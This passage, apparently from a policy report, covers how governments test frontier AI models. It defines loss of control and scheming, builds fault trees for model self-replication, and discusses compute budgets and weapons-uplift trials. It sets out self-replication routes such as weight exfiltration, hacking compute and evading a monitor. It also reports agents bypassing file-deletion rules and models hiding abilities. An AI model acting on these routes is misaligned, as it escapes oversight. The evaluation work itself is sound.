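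A definition from Tencent, the Chinese technology company, is much easier to score against. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts an event as a loss of control only if an agent takes an action its operator did not authorise, the action visibly changes something outside the agent, and nothing stops the change. The agent with the borrowed password meets all three conditions, but the chatbot and the model that hides an ability do not.

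Ying and colleagues ran agents through 1,800 simulated tasks, such as sorting email and moving data, and a program checked the final state of each simulation for unauthorised changes. When the agent's summary of its earlier work left out the restrictions and a forbidden action was available, 55% of runs in the main experiment ended in a loss of control. The rate was 62% in ten further areas of work, and fell to 0% there when the researchers restored the restrictions. Such a clear comparison requires a precise definition. But this definition has no minimum level of harm, so moving someone's meeting without permission counts as a loss of control.

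It also ignores attempts that fail. If an agent tries to break out of its permissions in 40 of 100 runs and the test software blocks 38 of them, its loss-of-control rate is 2%. The same agent would score far worse behind weaker software. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) criticises existing tests because few of them separate blocked attempts from successful ones. A tester should report both the 40%, which describes the agent, and the 2%, which describes the agent and its safeguards together.

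*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) distinguishes active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines human control, from passive loss of control, in which people stop supervising the system properly. The passive kind would not show up in any test of the model, so a tester would have to observe the people supervising it.

### Narrower definitions of scheming

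A common research definition of scheming is "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals", where a misaligned goal is one that people did not intend or want. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, break this into four claims:

- The system has goals that differ from people's.
- It tends to pursue them without being told to.
- It knows that people would object, so it hides what it is doing.
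- It knows that it is an AI system that people can prompt and train, and may try to influence that process.

Summerfield and colleagues at AISI note that a study may support only some of these claims. If a tester instructs a model to give wrong answers and it does, the test shows that the model can hide an ability, but not that it has a goal of its own. Testers therefore need to say in advance which claim they are testing and which innocent explanation they have to rule out.

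Other researchers disagree about which goals count. *SchemeArena* (2026) told its labellers to look for both deliberate hiding and a long-term goal of self-protection or gaining power. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) counts any covert misalignment, including coding agents that got round rules against deleting files to finish a task. Those agents would probably not be scheming under the *SchemeArena* definition, because their goal was to finish the task, not to gain power. *Scheming in the wild* also has a separate label, "scheming-related", for behaviour that resembles scheming or might lead to it.

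The table applies these definitions to the three cases.

| Definition | Chatbot ignores a formatting rule | Agent exceeds its permissions | Model hides an ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control, S. 2938 | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it disobeys an instruction |
| Loss of control, EU Code | Arguably | Yes | Arguably |
| Loss of control, International AI Safety Report | No | Only if people cannot regain control | No |
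| Loss of control, Ying and colleagues | No | Yes, if the action takes effect | No |
| Scheming, S. 2938 | No | Only if it deceives people | Yes |
| Scheming, Summerfield and colleagues | No | Only if it covertly pursues a misaligned goal | Only if it does so for a misaligned goal |
| Scheming, *SchemeArena* | No | Only if it secretly seeks power or self-protection | Only if it secretly seeks power or self-protection |

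The narrow definitions of scheming are harder to apply than the narrow definition of loss of control, because a program can check whether an agent deleted a file, but someone has to infer why. Testers can keep the broad names as headings and score specific events under them. For example, a tester could record whether an agent used a login that wasn't on its permitted list, whether it changed anything, and whether its final report mentioned this. Two people reading the same logs should then agree on the score, even if they disagree about whether the agent was scheming.

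### Working backwards from the harm

The AI Security Institute's research agenda describes how its Autonomous Systems team turns a broad danger into a set of tests. The team maps the ways control could fail, using methods from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. It compares these failures with the protections developers have or are likely to have, and asks which abilities would let a model defeat those protections. It then breaks each ability into smaller ones and builds tests for them.

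Testers start with a threat model, a step-by-step account of how the harm would happen. For self-replication, the steps might be that a model its developer uses internally as a coding agent copies its weights to an outside computer and starts the copy, which keeps running without the developer's permission.

**Fault tree analysis** begins with the final failure, called the top event, and works backwards through its possible causes. The analyst joins the causes with AND where all are necessary and with OR where any one is enough. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) applied this method to AI.

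In a simple tree for self-replication, the top event is a copy of the model running outside its developer's control. Three things must all happen: the weights leave the company, the model gets a suitable computer, and nobody stops the copy. The model could rent a computer or break into one, so an OR joins those two causes.

The tree makes it easy to find the smallest combinations of causes that would produce the top event, which engineers call minimal cut sets. This tree has two, one with a rented computer and one with a hacked computer. Both require the weights to leave the company, so protecting the weights would block both, while stopping the model from renting computers would block only one.

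An analyst can also assign a probability to each event. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the weights leave, a 50% chance that the model rents a computer, a 20% chance that it breaks into one, and a 50% chance that nobody stops the copy. If these events are independent, the model gets a computer by at least one route with probability 1 − (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.6. The chance of the top event is then 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 3%.

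These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to find. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) points out that no catastrophic loss of control has ever occurred, so there is no historical rate to use. The chances are also not independent, since a model that is good at hacking would be better both at stealing weights and at breaking into computers. For now, fault trees are more useful for finding what to test than for estimating how likely a disaster is.

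They can also miss failures in which every part works. **System-theoretic process analysis** (STPA) is designed to find these. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes four stages. The analyst first lists the losses to avoid and the dangerous situations that could cause them, then draws a diagram of who controls what. The third stage is to ask how each command in the diagram could become unsafe, and the fourth is to work out what could cause that.

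Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to an imaginary AI company that uses a coding agent internally. In their diagram, a safety team and a software engineer oversee the agent, which changes the company's code. The safety team can order the agent to be shut down, but this command is unsafe if it comes after the agent has already done something harmful. That could happen without anything breaking, because a warning sat in a queue or because company procedure required someone to approve the shutdown first.

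The team's material on AI companies' safeguards included a 30-minute monitoring delay, so a tester could give an agent 30 minutes in a copy of the company's systems and measure how much damage it can do. The company could separately run a drill to time how long its staff take to stop the agent.

STPA depends heavily on judgement. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts could draw a different diagram from the same material and find different hazards. A government programme could have two teams do the analysis separately and compare the hazards they find.

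### From abilities to tests

The fault tree and the STPA diagram describe events involving the model, the company's staff and other software. To design tests of the model, AISI has to identify the abilities the model itself would need. It arranges these in a **directed acyclic graph**, a diagram of boxes joined by one-way arrows that never form a loop. Each box is an ability, and each arrow runs from a smaller ability to a larger one that depends on it.

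A graph suits this better than a tree because one skill can support several others. For example, a model can use a command line both to copy its weights and to set up a new computer. If a model can't use a command line at all, a tester can expect it to fail at everything that depends on that skill. Without the graph, the tester might mistake those failures for several independent reasons for reassurance.

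For self-replication, the main branches could lead to four families of tasks:

1. **Getting the weights out.** The model has to copy a set of weights to somewhere it should not be able to send them.
2. **Getting resources.** It has to obtain money or computing power.
3. **Starting a copy.** It has to set up the weights on a new machine so that they run.
4. **Staying online.** The copy has to keep running after faults or attempts to remove it.

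Each family contains several tasks of different difficulty. AISI uses simulated websites and networks, so an agent can try to rent a computer without dealing with a real company. In one of its tests, a model has to smuggle out a set of weights while doing a legitimate job, without another language model detecting it. The result depends partly on how good that monitor is, so a pass against a weak one may show very little about whether the model could get past a real company's monitoring.

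### Reading a mixed result

Suppose a model passes every family of tests except getting the weights out. If the developer keeps the weights secure, the model probably cannot replicate by this route without help, and the developer knows which protection matters most. But if the developer publishes the weights, or a thief steals them, the model no longer needs the ability it lacks, and the same test result is much more worrying.

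A failure on an optional branch matters less than a failure on a required step. A model that cannot rent a computer but can break into one can still get access to a computer. Averaging its scores of 0% and 100% on those two tasks would give 50% and hide this. Testers should combine scores according to whether the steps are all required (AND) or are alternatives (OR), and publish the result for each branch.

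A model that passes every branch separately may still be unable to replicate. If it succeeds at each of four independent stages 80% of the time, it will complete the whole sequence in about 41% of attempts (0.8 to the power of four). Early mistakes can also make later stages harder, though an agent may be able to retry a stage that fails. AISI needs separate tests to find where a model is weak and tests of the full sequence to find out whether the parts work together.

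The graph covers only the routes its designers thought of. A model that fails one branch may find a route that isn't on the graph, particularly if it is better at hacking than they are. Completing the full sequence shows only that a model can replicate when asked, not that it would try to unasked.

### Setting a threshold

A threshold connects a test result to a decision. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes risk thresholds, which limit how likely and how severe a harm may be, from capability thresholds, which limit what a model can do before someone has to act. Most developers' safety frameworks use capability thresholds, which are easier to measure but rest on an assumption about how much harm a given ability would lead to.

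Testers can work backwards from a decision to the threshold. For self-replication, the decision might be to stop running a model on any machine with an open internet connection. Testers would use the graph to identify the abilities that would defeat the existing protections, choose tasks that measure those abilities, and decide how often the model has to succeed before the company acts. They might set the threshold slightly below the dangerous level, in case the test underestimates the model.

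The rule has to specify the number of runs. Suppose the company must act if a model completes the full sequence at least once in 20 runs. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would have about a 36% chance of failing all 20, in which case the company wouldn't have to act. With 60 runs, that chance drops to about 5%. The rule should also specify the model's tools and computing budget.

Some thresholds are based on how much danger a model adds to what already exists. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers compare their models with different baselines. The choice of baseline can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. If developers compare each new model only with the previous one, a series of small increases in danger could add up to a large one without any model crossing the threshold. A fixed baseline, such as what people can do with an internet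 search, avoids this.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* proposes a good check on the wording, which is that several evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict. "The model can meaningfully help with self-replication" would fail, because two careful people could read the same logs and disagree about "meaningfully". A version that would pass is "The model completes the full sequence at least once in 60 runs, using the agreed tools and budget".

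The threshold also has to be set before testing begins. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that experts agree on it while designing the evaluation. Otherwise, a company with a launch date has an incentive to find fault with a bad result. Suppose the threshold is half of the tasks and the model passes 52%. Somebody will probably object that two of the tasks were unfair. They may be right, but nobody would have looked so hard for unfair tasks if the model had scored 48%. Cautious testers can be biased too, and may lower the threshold after a result that frightens them.

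Testers may need to change a threshold after setting it, for example because they find a broken task or learn of a new way to attack a company's systems. They should then record the change and the reason, apply the new rule to every model they are comparing, and still report the result under the old rule. If a test reveals a serious danger that the threshold did not cover, the company should act on it anyway.

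## Getting access to a model and drawing out its full ability

A model can score below a threshold because it lacks the ability, because it refuses the task, or because the tester gave it poor tools or too little time. To tell these causes apart, the tester needs the right kind of access from the developer and must then work to get the model's best performance.

### Levels of access

Suppose a tester asks a model to break into a simulated water company, and it refuses. If the tester has only the public interface (the website or paid connection that customers use), the refusal shows what a customer would get from that request, but not whether the model could carry out the attack. The public interface is the right access for testing safeguards, because they have to be switched on for those tests, though it usually doesn't exist until the model is released.

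A version of the model with reduced or removed safeguards lets testers measure its ability. If the safeguards are only reduced, testers still have to read the logs of failed runs, because the model may still refuse some tasks, and a refusal can look like inability.

Reasoning traces, the steps that many models write out before they answer, can help explain a failure. In the water company test, the trace might show that the model misread an error message, which a better tool would fix, or that it had guessed it was in a test. Developers often show customers only a summary, so a tester may have to ask for the full trace. The AI Security Institute is studying whether monitoring these traces can reveal sandbagging. A trace that shows no sign of sandbagging is only weak reassurance, and the institute is also preparing for models whose reasoning people cannot read.

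A tester who has the weights can run the model on government computers, train it further and examine the numbers inside it as it works. Researchers call this white-box testing, whereas black-box testing uses only the model's inputs and outputs. AISI is trying out probes, simple detectors that look for signs of deception in the model's internal numbers. Further training matters because anyone who stole or downloaded the weights could also do it, and might teach the model a skill it lacked.

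Developers can allow some of this without giving up the weights. AISI has used privileged access to fine-tuning interfaces, which let testers train a model while it stays on the company's machines. Holding the weights would let a government run secret tests without sending the questions to the company, but the government would then have to guard a copy that is an attractive target for theft.

### The agreements with the US centre

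On 5 May 2026, the US centre, then called CAISI, announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to MeriTalk, it had already renegotiated its August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The original agreements covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks (The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*).

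NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes agreements that let CAISI evaluate models before their public release and continue assessing them afterwards. Developers "frequently" provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements support testing in classified settings, and specialists from across the government may take part. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased.

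That number is hard to interpret because NIST did not list the models, publish the results with the announcement or say how long a typical evaluation took. The 40 evaluations could include both quick checks and months-long projects. NIST also did not say whether any developer provides full reasoning traces or weights.

Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* points out that the agreements are voluntary and that the centre has no permanent legal standing. The article says that every major American frontier developer now takes part, although Meta is not one of the five. Anthropic renegotiated its agreement despite a dispute with the government. In March the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons, and two lawsuits were still unresolved in May. Voluntary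 access can evidently survive a serious dispute, though one example doesn't show that it usually will.

### The order and the bill

A White House official told Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, that the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 was ready by its August deadline. The order allows up to 30 days of early access but does not say what "access" includes, so a developer could presumably offer anything from a customer's account to the weights. It does call for protections against leaks, hacking, untrustworthy insiders and theft of the developer's intellectual property.

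S. 2938, a U.S. Senate bill, is much more specific about materials. It lets the Secretary of Energy request the weights, code and training data, as well as the "interface engine or other implementation" of the system, which seems to mean the software that runs it. Testers could use that software to reproduce the product customers get, and could search the training data for the answers to their own tests. But the bill sets no minimum testing period before release and no rules for protecting what a company hands over, so the Energy Department would have to set both.

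For most tests of ability, a month with a version of the model without safeguards would be more useful than a few days with the weights, because testers need time to learn how to get good work out of a new model. Testing just before release may also start too late, as critics of both measures have argued. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing their models.

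### Drawing out a model's ability

Testers call this work elicitation. For the simulated water company, it might go as follows:

1. **Prompts.** The tester states the goal clearly, explains the rules and tells the model to check its work. AISI also uses programs that generate and improve prompts automatically.
2. **Tools.** The model gets a command line and any specialist software the job needs, such as a program for analysing other programs.
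3. **Agent software.** The tester tries different designs for the agent's loop. On long runs, the software also has to summarise earlier work, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once.
4. **Repeated attempts.** The model can correct a failed answer or start again from the beginning.
5. **Computing budget.** The tester decides how many tokens the model may use before the run ends.

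With suitable access, the tester can also train the model on tasks similar to those in the test. It is best to develop the prompts and any training on practice tasks, separate from the real test. Otherwise the tester may find a prompt that suits only the test questions and mistake it for a general improvement.

Repeated attempts help much more on some tasks than on others. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let models submit up to 999 answers in a run. In half the runs, the software told the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the extra answers raised the success rate by 25 percentage points with this feedback and by 9 points without it.

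AISI also compared one long run with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. Using ten short runs raised success on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, only from 63% to 65%. Three of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath when the tokens were split across ten runs.

In these results, a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct. This is fair for hacking, because an attacker can see whether a stolen password works, but less fair when the user can't tell a good answer from a bad one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. A tester should choose a scoring rule based on how well the person in the threat model could tell which answers are correct.

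### How the computing budget changes the result

AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, tested how higher limits on tokens or turns affected models' performance on their private cyber tasks. They ran models released by the end of November 2025, with limits of 50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and that newer models gained more than older ones.

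In AISI's tests, success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. In AISI's example, a model might succeed 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. Adding another 5.4 points would require 100 million tokens. The sample was large enough to show this pattern but too small to give precise success rates.

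McFadyen and colleagues then looked beyond cybersecurity. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, five times per task with feedback and five times without, and also used AISI's data from two cyber tests. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above the usual published level, or above the largest published budget where these vary.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (percentage points) |
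|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the team used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. HealthBench is a counterexample, since a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference. Extra computing seems to help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program.

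AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a much larger gain, about 25%, on software tasks across TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. The two results are compatible because AISI's comparison starts at 1 million tokens, and most of the gain comes before the budgets of 7.3 million and 16 million tokens that some published tests already allow. A tester who sets a low limit to save money would miss that gain.

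Low token limits reduce performance most on long tasks. Across 78 of AISI's cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, models needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens for a task that took a person ten times as long. The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network, would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. No model completed the task with a budget below 30 million tokens.

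The token limit also affects estimates of progress. AISI uses an 80% time horizon, the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14. When AISI described this task set in an earlier post, its longest task took 12 hours. Unless AISI has since added longer ones, the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, and the tasks were too short to measure these models' horizon.

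The horizon also grew faster at the higher limit. Among models released over the previous year, it doubled every 40 to 50 days at that limit, compared with every 67 to 91 days at the lower one, according to The Decoder. An eightfold increase would therefore take about four to five months at the higher limit and about seven to nine at the lower. A government that planned its defences using results from the lower limit could be several months late. But the estimates cover only one year of leading models, so a few new results could change them considerably.

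### Choosing a budget

The March runs cost about $10 each on average at the 50-million-token limit, and all cost less than $60. At that average, giving a model five attempts at each of the 71 short cyber tasks in McFadyen and colleagues' data would cost about $3,550. That is a small sum for a government, although longer simulations cost more.

Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If 100 runs cost $10 each and 20 succeed, each success costs $50. The figure is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when the extra money is spent on runs that have no hope of succeeding. The lowest point is a good guide to what a profit-seeking criminal might spend. A hostile state might pay far more for a single success, so a tester who wants the upper limit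 should keep raising the budget until the results level off.

Sometimes scores are still rising when the token budget runs out. AISI found that increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% on two of its simulated networks, with no sign of a plateau and no special skill needed from the operator. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens when AISI tested it. In such cases, the tester should report the score as a minimum and state the budget.

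McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing results at a range of budgets and comparing models at the same budget. Results at small budgets are still worth reporting because they show what an attacker with little money could do. AISI now tests at several budgets and is trying to predict results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones.

### Automated tests or expert sessions

When the deadline is fixed, testers are more likely to run short of skilled people than of computing power. Those people can spend their time on a broad set of automated tests or on a few long sessions working directly with the model.

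Automated tests are quick to run on a new model, cover many abilities and can be repeated identically on the next one. They are better for measuring change over time or finding unexpected weaknesses or strengths. But AISI has found that they often miss the upper limit of what a model can do. They can also become too easy. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's set of short cyber tests, even with the 2.5-million-token limit.

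In AISI's expert sessions, specialists in cybersecurity and AI work as a team. They explore freely to find the model's limits and measure how little human help an agent needs to finish a task. This better represents a sophisticated attacker, who would also correct the model when it got stuck. But the result depends on which experts take part and what they think to try. A later team might get further only because it is more skilled, so these sessions are a poor way to compare models.

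A tester with 30 days could sensibly start the automated tests at once and let them run while the experts get to know the model. The experts could then concentrate on tasks where the model nearly succeeded or failed for a fixable reason. If there isn't time for every test, the tester should drop those least likely to affect a decision. For a model close to a dangerous threshold, another week of expert work is probably more useful than another hundred easy questions. The government knows very little about a model from a new developer, so testing a broad range of abilities should come first.

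## Testing whether a model helps people make weapons

Testers who examine a model for chemical, biological or nuclear risk measure uplift, which is how much closer the model brings a particular person to a weapon than the tools that person already has would. Explaining what a nerve agent does to the body provides almost no uplift, because a pharmacology textbook explains the same thing. But a model may provide a lot if it can work out why someone's experiment keeps failing, since that person would otherwise need an experienced colleague.

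A model can help someone make a weapon only where the obstacle is knowledge or skill. The main obstacle to making a nuclear weapon is getting the nuclear material, which is scarce and closely guarded, so better advice makes less difference. Governments also keep most of their testing of models for nuclear risks secret. Almost all the public evidence is therefore about biology and chemistry.

Organisations define uplift differently. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) found in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* that RAND, an American research institute, counts any improvement in human performance from AI, while AISI's definition concerns bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. OpenAI has used the word for the difference between two versions of a model, with no people involved. Two uplift figures may therefore measure different things.

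### Novices and experts

A model could triple a novice's chance of success and still leave that person very unlikely to succeed. Suppose 1,000 novices try to make a weapon, and a model raises each one's chance from 0.1% to 0.3%. That adds two successes. If 20 experts try and the model raises each one's chance from 10% to 20%, that also adds two, and the experts might build something more harmful. These invented numbers show why a tester should report the success rates with and without the model, as well as the ratio between them.

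Experts may gain more from a model because they know what to ask and notice when an answer is wrong. OpenAI tested this with GPT-4 in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). Accuracy scores on a ten-point scale were 0.88 points higher with the model among the 50 biology experts and 0.25 points higher among the 50 students. Neither gain was statistically significant, so the study is only weak evidence that experts benefit more.

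The result also depends on what the comparison group can use. If its members have only ordinary internet searches, the test measures how much difference AI as a whole has made. Giving them the best freely downloadable model instead measures what a new release adds. This is more useful to a company deciding whether to release a model, although the baseline rises as free models improve.

### Question sets

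The cheapest method is a set of questions that a computer can mark. One well-known set, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. They cover background knowledge that could be used for peaceful or harmful work.

Models now score well on these questions. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives results for four open models, which scored between 78% and 86% on biology and between 65% and 77% on chemistry. The weakest was Code World Model, which Meta built for programming. Its chemistry score was 64.6%, more than 20 points above the 43.3% that *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports for human experts. Since even a programming model can outscore experts, a high score does very little to show which models are dangerous. A low score is more useful, because a model that lacks the background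 knowledge probably can't help much with the harder work.

In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, RAND researchers Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how informative such tests still are. They used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. They found that many tasks were no longer informative, so a tester could drop the easy questions and lose almost no information. Models' recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may be relevant to real-world risks.

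Harder questions would still measure knowledge rather than the ability to use it. *SciHazard* (2026) criticises existing question sets for testing the recall of facts instead of realistic misuse. Finding fault with them helps justify the rival benchmark it introduces, but the US government has made a related point. NIST says in its draft guidance, AI 800-2, that automated benchmarks work less well when the evaluation involves people, as Smith (2026) reported in *NIST Seeks Input on Draft AI Benchmark Evaluation Guidance*.

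### DualChem

Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data for AI, published a harder question set called DualChem in October 2026. It was the first benchmark from Scale's research agreement with CAISSI, the US testing centre. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes 600 questions on laboratory chemistry topics such as designing molecules and purifying products. Chemists wrote the questions to be plausible from either a legitimate researcher or someone planning harm.

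Scale ran more than 30 frontier models on DualChem's 600 questions. They averaged about 50%, and the best reached about 67%, so the test can still separate strong models from weak ones. With 600 questions, though, the sampling error is about four points either way, so a model at 67% and one at 65% are effectively tied.

Scale also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who scored about 32% without a model and 48% with one. These people were not complete novices, and answering a question is much easier than making the substance. But comparing these scores does measure uplift, which testing a model alone cannot do.

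Models often recognised that a question could have harmful uses and then answered it anyway. Answering was sometimes reasonable, because a chemistry student might have asked the same thing, and a model that refused every ambiguous question would be useless to chemists. More worryingly, refusals hardly depended on the danger, although Sehwag had expected models to refuse most often when the risk was high and the benefit low, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The models' ratings of how serious a question was also agreed only weakly with experts' ratings. A developer that relies on the model's judgement to block dangerous chemistry is therefore taking a risk, though a separate filter might still catch the request.

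The government chose chemistry as the subject, and its specialists advised on the scope and the types of question. Scale produced the results itself. It says it has kept the questions private, which protects the test but means that outsiders have to trust the company's account of what the questions measure.

### Written tasks marked by experts

In a long written task, the model writes a complete plan or laboratory procedure, and specialists mark it against a list of what a workable answer needs. The specialists should not know which answers came from a model. An expert can see that a plan would fail if nine of its ten steps are right but the tenth contains a fatal mistake, whereas the same steps marked as quiz answers would score 90%.

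This shows whether the model can put its knowledge together, but not whether anyone could carry out the plan. Marking is also slow. If two specialists each spend two hours on each of 50 answers, the marking takes 200 hours, and these specialists are already hard to hire.

*SciHazard* warns that AI models used to mark answers lack specialist knowledge and rely on superficial features of the text. A confident, well-organised plan with a fatal error could easily get a high mark. *SciHazard* proposes its own automated score, which looks up reference material, and claims that this score agrees with experts more than other methods do. A government would still be wise to have people mark a sample of the answers before relying on any automated score.

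### Expert probing

Expert probing is much like AISI's expert sessions in cybersecurity. Weapons specialists can check the model's advice against knowledge that never appears in a public test, and CAISI's agreements with developers let the specialists do this in classified settings.

A specialist who questions a model directly can recognise a single piece of advice that might matter more than many quiz answers. But there is usually no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much the model added. The specialist may also have drawn out the advice with a good question that a novice would not have asked. If the sessions are classified, the public may learn only the conclusion.

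### Randomised trials

A randomised trial measures uplift directly. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model, give everyone the same task and compare how well they do. With enough people, the two groups should be similar in every other way, so the model probably caused any large difference in results.

The easiest trials to run take place at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems that took up to 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks where the study could make that comparison.

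The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. This suggests that the novices were not using the models' full abilities, and that people with more practice might gain more. About 90% of the participants reported little difficulty in getting information that could have harmful uses, despite the models' safeguards.

Laboratory work also requires a person to handle equipment, follow a procedure for weeks and notice when something has gone wrong. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models help with this by giving 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Of the novices with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

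Those percentages match 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. With so few finishers, one person more or less would noticeably change the result. Participants with models tended to get further through the intermediate steps. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues combined the results of the separate tasks and estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely.

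The computer trial found a much larger effect, and the two intervals do not quite overlap. The studies measured different things, so the comparison is imprecise, but it suggests that testers should not assume that uplift on written problems carries over to the laboratory.

### How large an effect the laboratory trial could detect

Researchers usually want a trial to have at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at a 5% significance level. Hong and colleagues' trial had about 76 people in each group, and 6.6% of the group without models finished. By a standard calculation, the trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the models raised completion to about 22%, or 17 finishers, which is more than three times the rate without them.

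If models had really doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, the trial would have had about a one in four chance of detecting it. Detecting a doubling reliably would have taken about 320 people in each group, or 640 in total. Kelly and colleagues recommend a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims about cause and effect. To meet that standard, completion with models would have had to reach about 29%.

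The trial is therefore good evidence that the models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence that they gave no help. A 95% interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from roughly 0.2 to 2.8, so the result does not rule out that the models doubled the completion rate.

The trial also used models from mid-2025. Developers have released much stronger ones since, and RAND found that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult biology tasks, so the result may no longer hold. Nobody appears to have published a similar trial with 2026 models. Any new trial should count success on each stage as well as on the full sequence, because a stage that half the participants pass gives much more information than a sequence that almost everyone fails.

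### Problems that practitioners report

Uplift trials are hard to run well. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had run or were running such studies in biology, cybersecurity and other fields. The typical study they discussed had about 110 participants, so the laboratory trial, with 153, was fairly large for the field. Two people worked on both the paper and the laboratory trial.

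The developer may update the model during the trial. One practitioner planning a cybersecurity study noticed that a model refused many more requests after an update, and the old version was no longer available. If everyone gets an update at once, the trial no longer measures a single model, and if some participants get it earlier than others, the comparison between them can be spoiled. The practitioners propose that the developer keep one version available, unchanged, until the trial ends. A government could make this a condition when negotiating access to a model.

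Participants in the comparison group may cheat by using AI, which tends to make uplift look smaller than it is. They can open a chatbot on a phone, whereas patients in a drug trial usually can't get the new drug elsewhere. Practitioners suggested restricted laptops, blocked websites and an amnesty at the end, when people can admit to using AI so that researchers can leave out their results. An amnesty makes it easier to be honest, but leaving people out can also bias the comparison if those who cheated were the most determined participants.

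Participants also differ from the people a government worries about. Researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they use students or professionals, who have other motives and may give up sooner. Results also depend on how skilled participants are with AI. The one interviewee from an AI company expected little uplift for a complete beginner, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use the tools. A trial of today's beginners may therefore underestimate what a model will let people do two years after its release.

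A trial can also overstate how much a model helps, because participants know whether they have one. Those who do may try harder or feel more confident, while the others may become discouraged. Researchers can at least keep graders from knowing which group each participant was in.

Each trial covers only one or a few of the routes to a harm, so a model that doesn't help people with one route may still help with another. Practitioners worried that officials would read too much into a negative result. Companies' reports often make this worse by leaving out basic facts, such as whether participants had a day or a week. The findings also go out of date quickly, because testing a new model properly requires a new group of people.

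The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and most interviewees worked in the United States. Other practitioners might rank the problems differently, but several of them would arise in almost any trial of a commercial chatbot.

### NIST's draft guidance

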